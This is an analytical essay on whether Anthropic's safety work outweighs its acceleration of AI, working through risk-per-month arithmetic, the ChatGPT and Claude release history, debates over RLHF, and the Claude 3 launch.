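# Why an AI lab's safety benefit is harder to estimate than its acceleration of AI

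## The two estimates and what each is built from

Anthropic is an American company that trains the Claude family of large AI models and sells access to them. It is a frontier lab, a company whose models are among the most capable yet built. It also thinks AI could be dangerous and puts part of its effort into preventing a catastrophe, such as human extinction, permanent loss of control to AI, or mass death through misuse of AI. Much of that effort goes into alignment, the attempt to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend.

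People have long disputed whether a developer like Anthropic makes the world safer. The answer depends on two effects. Anthropic may bring dangerous AI forward by building strong models and competing with other labs, and its safety work may make that AI less dangerous. An acceleration estimate is a figure, usually in weeks or months, for how much earlier dangerous AI capabilities arrive because of a lab or one of its actions. A safety-benefit estimate is a figure, in percentage points, for how much a lab's safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe. Someone who has weighed both can give a net-impact verdict, which is a judgement of whether the lab raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe overall.

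### The founding bet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, half of their thesis is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded labs are at the frontier, so such labs have to be there. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. It also acknowledges a "difficult trade-off", since this research could itself hasten the deployment of dangerous systems.

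Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document on how its models should behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defines winning that bet as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Amodei expects this to happen through a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt published safety techniques and match responsible practices for fear of losing recruits and customers. The essay grants that the race works best for the company in front, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

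Critics pointed to this acceleration early. In the online discussion after Anthropic's 2023 statement, one reader wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that professed the most concern for safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other. Another replied that Anthropic deserved credit for holding Claude back when releasing it would have brought money and attention. Both assumed that Anthropic had sped up AI to some extent and shown some restraint, but they disagreed about how much.

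### The sum

The simplest way to set the two effects side by side is this:

change in risk = (months of acceleration × risk per month) − risk removed by safety work

Risk per month is the number of percentage points by which the risk of catastrophe rises when dangerous AI arrives one month earlier. If a lab brings dangerous AI forward by two months and each month adds 0.1 points, its safety work has to remove more than 0.2 points for the lab to reduce risk overall.

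People who quote acceleration in months often leave risk per month unstated, as if a month were a harm in itself. It becomes one only if the world would have used the month well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) works this out formally, under the name "value of a month". In its model an extra month before dangerous AI arrives has two consequences. Safety knowledge grows, which multiplies all the hazard still ahead by e^−σ, where σ stands for the productivity of safety research. But the world also spends one more month living with AI at its current level, and that carries some danger too. For small σ, then:

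risk per month ≈ σ × hazard still ahead − danger of one more month at the current level

Hazard here means accumulated risk, and when the total is small, 0.01 of hazard is about one percentage point. The following examples use invented values and leave out the last term. If σ is 0.02 and the hazard ahead is 0.25, a month is worth about half a percentage point. If σ is 0.001 and the hazard ahead is 0.1, a month is worth about a hundredth of a point. Neither pair of values is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of fifty.

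The last term can turn the result negative. In one special case in the paper, all the risk comes from time spent at each capability level and none from reaching a new one, so delay increases the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds a version of this inside a single scenario. A month's pause at the start of takeoff, the period of very fast progress, removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, which is at most 11 percentage points of probability and fewer if much hazard remains. The value then falls, and it drops below zero after about sixteen months, because existing models are dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to prevent. If the pause moves computing power from capability research to safety research, the first month removes 0.255 instead.

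The harm from a month of acceleration therefore depends heavily on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn too little from the models of that time about aligning dangerous ones, but an extra year or two now could "greatly reduce the risk". If he is right, Anthropic did very little harm if it only shortened 2023 by a month, and would do a lot by shortening 2027 by a month, yet an acceleration estimate counts the two equally.

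A speed-up may also lower other dangers. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt to model the question, estimates that other extinction risks fall by 0.16 percentage points for each year sooner that advanced AI arrives, or a little over 0.01 points a month. That small reduction is enough to cancel the lower of the two monthly values above. The model gives no figure for how much the same one-year speed-up would raise the risk from AI itself, which is the most important number for this calculation.

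### Why months leave a record

Both estimates compare what happened with a counterfactual, or what would have happened if the lab had not existed or had acted differently. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so we can only reconstruct it from evidence. For acceleration, that evidence includes models' release dates, the weeks or months before rivals release comparable models, and outside estimates of the computing power used for each. These are traces, meaning public or measurable records that an effect leaves behind.

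A trace can set bounds on the estimate of acceleration. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay in which Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading lab had never existed, the runner-up would have reached the same point within a few months, so the leader's own models can hardly have moved the frontier by years.

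The true acceleration could exceed that ceiling. The runner-up may have got there so soon because it had a leader to imitate; a reader in the 2023 discussion suggested that knowing a result is possible is often most of what it takes to reproduce it. A strong competitor can also frighten rivals into hurrying and excite investors about the whole industry. Other effects could make the acceleration smaller. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, by someone who was considering a job at the company and had interviewed staff, reports the argument that Anthropic draws away money and customers that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, which already meant to go as fast as it could. These objections can raise or lower an estimate of a few months, but the estimate still starts from the same dates.

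The safety side has fewer traces of the right kind. A lab can count the papers it published or the harmful requests its filters blocked. It cannot count catastrophes that failed to happen, least of all ones that would have come from AI systems nobody has built yet. What fills the gap is a prior, the probability or range a person holds before looking at a given piece of evidence. Two people with opposite priors about Anthropic can look at the same release dates and end up a few weeks apart. Give them the same alignment paper and they may stay where they were, with good reason, since noisy evidence ought to move a careful person only a little. (Statisticians call the corresponding correction shrinkage.)

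An estimate is firm here if observations limit it to a narrow range, and soft if it varies widely with the assumptions of whoever makes it.

### The chain behind the benefit

The last term of the sum looks like a single number, but it is a product of several:

risk removed = P(the threat is real) × P(the work addresses it) × P(the lab that matters adopts it) × P(nobody else would have done it in time) × P(it suffices)

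Each probability is conditional on favourable outcomes at the earlier steps. The threat is real if a catastrophe of that kind would occur without the work. The lab that matters is the one that trains the dangerous model, which may well not be Anthropic.

The chance that every condition in a chain holds falls quickly as the chain gets longer. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes this point about Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it rates the best from any frontier company but which still depends on at least eight conditions. If each of eight conditions independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold 43 percent of the time. The essay recommends having alternatives, so that a plan survives the failure of any one part. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes the company's research as a portfolio for much the same reason. Each line of work has its own chain, and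 the benefit is the chance that at least one chain holds.

Outsiders have questioned adoption more than any other link. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 statement, Andy Matuschak asked whether other labs would take any notice of published safety work, and why they would. Amodei later answered partly with an anecdote about hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and the anecdote is some evidence for it because Amodei is the person best placed to observe it. But the anecdote doesn't give a rate of adoption, and a company can be interested in a practice without using it on a dangerous model.

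Even when rivals end up with the same practice as Anthropic, it is uncertain how much Anthropic influenced them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards for more capable models. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, notes that some of the resemblance may come from large labs responding separately to similar regulatory pressure. If so, Anthropic deserves less credit than the resemblance suggests.

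"Others would have done it anyway" is also a common defence against the charge of harm, but the same argument reduces the benefit a lab can claim. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research and turned out to make chatbots much more useful. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the speed-up was small, partly because it became increasingly certain that somebody would have developed the method. A commenter replied that the safety benefit must then have been close to nothing too. The answer in the thread was that doing something sooner, and doing it differently, still matters. That is right, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls the defence a dangerous argument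 and holds that the downsides are higher than they appear.

Anthropic's bet assumes that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, but that the safety work would not happen without Anthropic. This assumption is coherent because every lab has a commercial reason to build stronger models, while fewer have one to study how those models fail. It is harder to defend for safety methods that also have commercial value, as RLHF did, because rivals would have wanted those anyway.

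### What happens to the ranges

Some arithmetic shows how the two estimates compare. All the numbers here are invented.

If Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by 1 to 5 months, and the risk per month is between 0.01 and 0.5 points, then the harm is between 0.01 points (1 × 0.01) and 2.5 points (5 × 0.5). This range is 250-fold, mostly because the risk per month varies by a factor of 50; the number of months varies only by a factor of 5.

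For the benefit, suppose each of the five links in the chain has a middle value of 0.3 and could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, giving a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The middle value of the product is then 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percentage points. How far off the product could be depends on whether the errors are related. If they are independent, some links will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which makes the product uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, either way. If all five links are too high, or all too low, the factor is 3^5, or 243.

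A factor of 12 "either way" and a 250-fold range from bottom to top are different measures, and a fair comparison has to treat both sides alike:

| Invented example | Middle value | Range if errors are independent | Range if errors move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, in months | 2.2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Harm from acceleration, in points | 0.16 | 0.02 to 1.3 | 0.01 to 2.5 |
| Benefit from safety work, in points | 0.24 | 0.02 to 2.8 | 0.001 to 59 |

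Acceleration is clearly the more certain estimate in months, but it loses most of that advantage when the months are converted into risk. If the errors are independent, the harm is uncertain by a factor of about 8 in either direction and the benefit by a factor of about 12, a difference too small to base an argument on. The gap is wide only in the last column, where one mistaken attitude affects every step of the chain.

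Someone with a great deal of faith in Anthropic may well overestimate the quality of the work, its uptake by other labs and its sufficiency all at once. But errors in some of the links partly offset each other. If alignment is easy, the work is more likely to suffice, but the threat is less likely to be real and other labs are more likely to solve the problem without help. A factor of 243 is therefore an upper limit, and even the factor of 12 may be too large for someone who is mainly unsure how hard alignment is.

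The invented range for risk per month may also be too narrow. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the first month is worth several points or more on most assumptions about the remaining hazard, far above the 0.5 used here, and later months have negative value.

### One belief behind both terms

Alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, appears twice in the calculation. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three scenarios for this difficulty and how the company would be useful in each.

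In the optimistic scenario, there is very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures because existing techniques such as RLHF are largely sufficient. The main remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic writes that this makes the stakes of its actions much lower. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and the company's main contribution would be to find safe ways of training powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so the useful course is to gather evidence of that and persuade the world's institutions to stop.

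The three views can be compared using only two links of the chain, the probability that the threat is real and the probability that the work suffices. With invented values again, an optimist might put these at 0.02 and 0.9, for a product of about 0.02. Someone in the middle might say 0.4 and 0.5, for a product of 0.2. A pessimist might say 0.95 and 0.01, for a product of about 0.01. With these values, safety research is worth about ten times as much on the middle view as on the optimist's, and about twenty times as much as on the pessimist's.

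Risk per month has nearly the same form, because it is also the product of how much danger lies ahead and how much work can reduce it. Losing a month of research adds little risk if alignment is easy, because there is little to fix, or if it is impossible, because the research would fail anyway. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows a related pattern in how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. It measures outcomes by the life expectancy of people now alive, so deaths from ordinary causes during the wait count against waiting. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best choice is to launch at once if safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year. The best wait is 9.4 years if the work removes 10 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent, and about one year at 99 percent. In that last case, the early months are extremely valuable but the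 later ones are not.

A person therefore cannot choose a risk per month and a value for safety work separately. Someone who says Anthropic adds half a percentage point of risk for each month it accelerates AI, because alignment researchers badly need the time, has already assumed that alignment research gets results, and some of those results may be Anthropic's. Likewise, a defender who credits the company's research with large reductions in risk has to accept that its competition adds substantial risk with each month it takes away from everyone else's research.

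*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* lists as one premise of the company's bet that its work brings an alignment solution forward by more than it brings human-level AI forward. When both effects are measured in months, the comparison depends mostly on which number is larger, and risk per month matters little. But only the estimate for AI can draw on release dates. Nobody knows when alignment would have been solved without Anthropic, or whether it will be solved at all. The post also notes that both effects depend on whether language models lead to human-level AI. If they don't, Anthropic's research on them is less useful, but its contribution to the race is also less dangerous.

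The pessimistic scenario fits the pattern worst. Research may be worthless in that scenario, but extra time could still help, because governments could use it to agree on a halt. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland may still value a month of slowdown no more than Amodei does, because people's views on alignment don't determine how much they value a month. To use invented figures again, if eighteen months of work would cut a 20-point risk to 10, each month removes a little over half a point. If ten years would cut a 60-point risk to almost nothing, the average month removes half a point.

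A critic in the 2023 discussion argued that scaling up frontier models is fine if alignment is close to automatic and very risky if it is nearly impossible, so a lab with a portfolio spread across the scenarios still needs to know which one is true. An Anthropic employee had described the company's collective view at the time as close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", with little evidence so far to shift it, and called even a 33 percent chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". Evidence may be slow to come because, by Anthropic's own account, the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

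## ChatGPT and Claude: how far a product release brought AI forward

In the spring of 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, although the public had no comparable chatbot. Anthropic explained in its 2023 statement that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities and had prioritized using the model for safety research. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

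OpenAI had narrowed that gap by releasing ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to hurry out a chatbot after the company heard that Anthropic was working on one, and that they did so in two weeks. The longer text of the story in Inside Retail dates the rumours to mid-November. It adds that some OpenAI employees had already been building a "super-assistant" while the co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, and that officials at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, the company's next large model.

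GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until March, the rumour about Claude brought ChatGPT forward by about 15 weeks. Counterfactual dates are rarely this specific, and this one comes from people close to the events, but it is much weaker evidence than an actual release date. OpenAI had only "considered" March, and the sources were anonymous and recalling events from three and a half years earlier. OpenAI also had two chat projects of its own, so the rumour probably affected when it released a chatbot much more than whether it did.

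The release dates alone don't show any of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months before Anthropic released Claude, which makes it look as if Anthropic merely followed. In the 2023 discussion of Anthropic's statement, one critic guessed that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but put the probability at only about 30 percent. The Reuters account supports the part of that guess about timing.

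Another participant in that discussion ranked a lab's options from least to most acceleration of AI: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it. Anthropic seems to have aimed for secrecy but built a model that competitors heard about. The same participant pointed out that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision. That is a fair point about blame, but an estimate of Anthropic's effect on acceleration has to include Altman's reaction, because the rumour that prompted it would not have existed without Anthropic.

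### Karnofsky and the 3 to 5 months

The harm from releasing a chatbot 15 weeks early depends mainly on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives as a result. People argued about this in 2023 in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky lists a "successful, careful AI lab" among four kinds of work that could lower the risk, but calls it the trickiest of the four and the one with the greatest potential for harm. Karnofsky discloses being married to Anthropic's president, who owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

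Karnofsky thought such a lab could keep its contribution to the race small by never releasing anything more advanced than other labs had already released. A commenter objected that even staying near the frontier puts pressure on the leader, which speeds up research and makes careless releases more likely. Karnofsky agreed that the effect runs in that direction but expected it to be small in a field with many competitors, and asked for numbers.

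The commenter replied that the field did not have lots of players, because nobody else had deployed anything at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT unchanged for longer, and then gone longer without adding plugins and the tool for running code to GPT-4. The commenter guessed that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and sped up AI by 3 to 5 months, mostly by bringing forward the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

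Karnofsky mainly objected that this treats two different dates as one. Releasing a product some months early doesn't necessarily bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The commenter replied that it had, if anything, been brought forward by more than the product was, because ChatGPT had attracted investment, talent and demand for computing power earlier than they would otherwise have come, and AI would itself speed up later AI research. The commenter also thought ChatGPT was more than an ordinary product release because it had changed the whole industry.

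Karnofsky then asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but still released GPT-4 on the same day. Research would have continued in the meantime. The companies that mattered most were already active and had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. But politicians would have started paying attention later, which counts in favour of the early release for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

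The two sides disagreed partly about what drives investment. If ChatGPT created so much excitement that investment was limited only by the time it took to move money and people into AI, then releasing it earlier brought that investment forward. If investors respond to how capable the best visible systems are, most of the money would have come with GPT-4 anyway. Karnofsky expected the answer to be somewhere in between, and noted that image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investment then.

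Karnofsky's version holds GPT-4's release date fixed, which leaves out half of the commenter's claim. The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic hurried GPT-4 as well. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the rumours about Claude, so the rumours can't have shortened the training. They could have shortened the testing and preparation before release, which took seven months. Anthropic's existence from 2021 may have put pressure on OpenAI before the rumours, but Reuters' sources describe only the scramble in November.

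Karnofsky also reported having been more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022. By 2023 ChatGPT was already out, and one more competitor seemed likely to add much less. That reasoning is sensible for deciding whether to support a careful lab in 2023, but an assessment of Anthropic's whole record also has to include the earlier period, when a new competitor had more influence.

### Christiano and the 1 to 4 weeks

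In January 2023, a few months before that exchange, Paul Christiano defended research on RLHF, a method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, against a similar charge. In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Researchers use those choices to train a second model to predict how much people will like an answer, then train the first model to write answers that get high predicted ratings. An older alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good examples.

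A critic in the comments argued that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from earlier models, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. Christiano thought OpenAI would have had much the same success with supervised fine-tuning. He believed ChatGPT took off because anybody could use it and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

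Some evidence on RLHF itself came from two versions of one model that OpenAI had sold, the earlier made with supervised fine-tuning and the later with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them, though OpenAI may also have improved the later version in other ways. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour had made it a poor product, and which outsiders guessed Microsoft had built without RLHF. If the guess was right, RLHF mattered more commercially than Christiano allowed.

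The critic estimated that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, that this total could easily vary by half, and that about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. By this estimate, $50 billion to $125 billion of investment depended on product success, and attributing $10 billion of it to ChatGPT seemed reasonable.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure implausible, because people could make a similar claim about GPT-3, GPT-4, Google, better chips and OpenAI's existence, and all these effects together would exceed the total variation in investment. Christiano later withdrew part of this objection. Independent effects of plus or minus $10 billion partly cancel, because some raise investment while others lower it. A hundred of them produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

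Once Christiano saw how broadly the critic was defining investment, the two nearly agreed on the amount of money involved. Ten billion dollars was a 2 to 5 percent increase in investment. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, forward by 1 to 2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Counting all effects, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks.

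Christiano did not set out a formula for turning money into weeks, but a simple one gives similar results. Suppose investment multiplies by a factor G every year, and a product permanently raises it by a fraction x. Investment then reaches each later level sooner, by

time gained in years = ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

If investment triples every year, a 2 percent rise brings AI forward by about one week and a 5 percent rise by a little over two, close to Christiano's figures. If investment grows by only 30 percent a year, the same rises bring it forward by about 4 and 10 weeks, because without the product the field would have taken longer to raise the extra money. The formula assumes that AI progress depends only on money. If it also depends on things money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers, the gain is smaller.

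The starting figures were uncertain too. Another commenter calculated that a large technology company would need about 55,000 people working on AI to invest $50 billion in it in a year, when such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. This commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. Adding $10 billion would raise that total by 20 percent, which is almost nine weeks under the formula if investment triples every year. The critic might also have overestimated the $10 billion.

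The critic's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. The critic thought that money invested because of ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so might speed up its arrival 3 to 5 times as much. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. The critic added the remaining weeks for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than anybody could yet see. The critic worried especially about Google and Microsoft, considering them less careful than the leading labs and likely to make regulation harder. Another participant thought that large companies might welcome regulation, since they could afford the costs more easily than smaller rivals could.

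### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano also based his defence on the expectation that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic doubted this because Anthropic was the only other lab with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

In February 2023 the AI company Conjecture replied with *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, which argues that AI research was not an efficient market where somebody quickly picks up every good idea. Few people worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they had little commercial pressure to look for improvements. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to reason in steps before answering. A small circle of hobbyists knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and labs then started training models to do it. An idea that looks obvious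 to the people working on it can therefore go unused for years.

This is a good reason not to assume a replacement would have come quickly. It applies less to ChatGPT than to RLHF, because OpenAI already had two chat projects under way and was discussing a launch date.

Conjecture also answered Christiano's argument that avoiding RLHF would only lead people to underestimate AI for longer and face a more abrupt change later. It said that revealing what a model can do is in practice no different from discovering new capabilities, so it also speeds up progress. It added that if every alignment researcher dismissed a small acceleration as unimportant, the accelerations would soon add up. The second point holds even if Christiano was right about each case.

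Conjecture's other main argument was that a small early push to AI capabilities compounds. It drew capabilities as an exponential curve to show that such a push leads to a much larger difference in capability at a later date. But an acceleration estimate measures how much sooner AI reaches a given capability, and on an exponential curve that amount of time stays the same. A push worth three weeks in 2023 still brings the dangerous level forward by three weeks, however steep the curve has become by then.

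This holds even if AI speeds up AI research. If the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got, a field with a three-week head start goes through the same stages three weeks early. Karnofsky made a similar objection to the commenter, arguing that investment, talent and impressive demonstrations were all going to arrive at some point, and that bringing them forward by three months gives no clear reason for the final result to come more than three months early.

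A release can bring AI forward by more than its original head start if it permanently speeds up progress, for example by drawing in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. If progress runs 1 percent faster over what would have been ten years, it reaches the same point about five weeks sooner. Christiano suspected that new entrants mattered more than the weeks gained, and the critic worried most about them too. Neither could measure how many would have entered anyway.

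### Can both estimates be right?

The estimates are easier to compare in weeks, alongside the 15 weeks by which OpenAI may have brought ChatGPT forward.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | AI arrives earlier by | As a share of 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release with no such release | 1 to 4 weeks | 7 to 27% |
| Christiano's critic | ChatGPT's release with no such release | 8 to 16 weeks | 53 to 107% |
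| Karnofsky's commenter | About nine months with Anthropic and without it | 13 to 22 weeks | 87 to 147% |

Christiano's estimate and the one from Karnofsky's commenter could in principle both be right, because Christiano's covers one product, while the commenter's covers everything Anthropic caused in that period, including an earlier GPT-4. But if ChatGPT accounts for only 1 to 4 weeks, the rest of Anthropic's influence has to account for 9 to 21 weeks. That would require that, without Anthropic, GPT-4 would have come out months later and nearly all of that delay would have carried over to transformative AI.

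That seems unlikely. OpenAI's researchers had the finished GPT-4 from August 2022 and could start on the next model before its release. Some products plausibly came out three to five months earlier, but a few weeks is a more plausible estimate for transformative AI. The critic's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would be right only if ChatGPT had permanently sped up the race between the large companies. That could well have happened, and it is the main reason not to treat Christiano's estimate of four weeks as an upper limit.

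Anthropic is also responsible for only part of the ChatGPT effect if OpenAI might have hurried for some other reason. None of the figures in the table include Anthropic's effect on the race before 2022 or after 2023.

The estimates range from 1 week to 22. The invented example in the previous section let acceleration vary by only a factor of 5. Here, informed people differed by a factor of about 20, even though the product was well documented, its release date was known, and there was eventually testimony about the alternative date. Even if they had agreed on the 15 weeks, they could still have disagreed about how much of a product's head start carries over to the technology behind it, which release dates can't settle.

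### The benefit had no figure

One commenter told Christiano that if others would not have developed RLHF anyway, the research had done net harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that this would show only that the research had some negative effect, which people would have to compare quantitatively with the positive ones. The discussion included an estimate of the harm, in weeks, but not of the benefit.

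Christiano instead gave reasons why early work on RLHF was beneficial. It let researchers move on to the next problem sooner. It also encouraged developers to adopt a fairly clean and flexible method, in which they can change what they reward, rather than the improvised fixes they might otherwise have settled for.

Christiano acknowledged the best argument on the other side. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, because most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models like GPT-3 and were only starting to work on later ones. These methods include having AI systems debate each other to help a person judge an answer, and breaking a hard question into easier ones. Christiano had expected them to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

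In its statement of the same year, Anthropic argues that RLHF was safety research because later work depended on it. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles. Another is automated red-teaming, in which AI systems search for inputs that make a model misbehave. These methods are evidence of a benefit, and a historian could trace how one led to another, but Anthropic did not estimate by how many percentage points they reduced risk.

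The discussion under Karnofsky's post also put a number only on the acceleration. Karnofsky asked the commenter for a quantitative case that a careful lab's harms outweigh its benefits, and the commenter gave an estimate in months. Karnofsky wrote only that the potential benefits "seem big". The post names several, such as money for alignment work, practices that other labs can copy, and a place where people who worry about alignment can gain experience and credibility. The most ambitious is that a lab with a lead of several months could use its own AI to do huge amounts of alignment research. Each of these could matter a great deal, but the post doesn't give even a rough figure for any of them.

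### The charge against Claude 3

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, critics accused it of doing what it had avoided in 2022. Several people believed the company had promised not to push the frontier. The investor Dustin Moskovitz got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Another person, who talked with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the standard. Some of the critics accepted that Anthropic had never made this a firm public commitment.

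*Anthropic AI made the right call*, an April 2024 defence of the release of Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, argued that people who dislike the spread of language models had some reason to be unhappy about more good ones, but that people who worry about superintelligence should be glad of the release. One reader replied that this missed the main complaint, that Anthropic had misled people about its plans. The complaint also matters for acceleration, because Karnofsky's argument that a careful lab need not speed things up much relied on the lab releasing nothing more advanced than its rivals had. If Anthropic no longer followed that rule, the argument no longer applied to it.

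Whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier depended on the comparison. Anthropic advertised it as setting a new standard on common tests. Sceptics answered that on most of those tests it did not do much better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and that it did worse than a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in November 2023. One critic, who thought Anthropic had done a lot of harm overall, considered this release fairly harmless because the advertised lead was misleading. At the end of March, though, Claude 3 overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Willison (2024), a programmer who follows the field closely, remarked that it had taken a year for anyone to catch up with GPT-4.

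People again estimated the acceleration. One guessed that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months. Another, in a longer analysis, thought OpenAI was unlikely to release its next model any sooner, but allowed that it might learn something from Claude 3 about how to build better models, which would shorten timelines by three months at worst.

According to the same analysis, OpenAI could hardly save three months by cutting the main training or the later training that makes a model useful, because it needed a model better than Claude 3. That left safety testing and product development. If a lab releases a model three months early by testing it less, observers will record a faster race, but the technology may be no further along. The harm is then a less safe release, which should be counted as added risk because a figure for months of acceleration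 doesn't include it. The writer was not much worried about this for the next model, but thought it could set a precedent for later and more dangerous ones.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* reaches a similar conclusion about a later period, when there were more AI companies but still few at the frontier. It says Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little", mainly because its presence makes OpenAI more willing to rush out products with less care. It also says that Anthropic's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI probably sped things up significantly, but gives no number for either. It suggests that another lab openly aiming for AGI could draw more companies and governments into the race and make them more hostile to one another, which could make the race more dangerous even if it was no faster.

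### What a lag between labs can show

Claims about which lab is pushing the frontier usually rest on how far other labs lag behind the leader. The simplest measure of a lag is the time between the leader's first release of a model of some quality and another lab's first match. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Anthropic released a chatbot about three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took about a year to pass GPT-4 in the votes on Chatbot Arena, and according to Inside Retail, it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. All three figures are correct, but they use different definitions of a match.

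Capability indices are meant to make the comparison less arbitrary. Research groups such as Epoch AI combine many tests into a single scale, so that they can still compare models after the older tests have become too easy. The lag is then the time between two labs reaching the same score. An index smooths out the oddities of any one test, but it can still favour a lab whose models happen to be good at tasks that are easy to mark.

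Other estimates start from the amount of computation used in training. For a standard language model, the number of calculations is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Labs now rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders often have to estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed, the length of training, and a guess at the share of that time the chips spent on useful work.

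The formula for investment also converts a difference in computing power into time. If the largest training runs grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic says they did in the mid-2010s, a lab with a third of the leader's computing power is a little under six months behind. If they grow fourfold a year, the same lab is more than nine months behind. Both figures measure only the lag in resources, and a lab with better methods can achieve more with less computing power.

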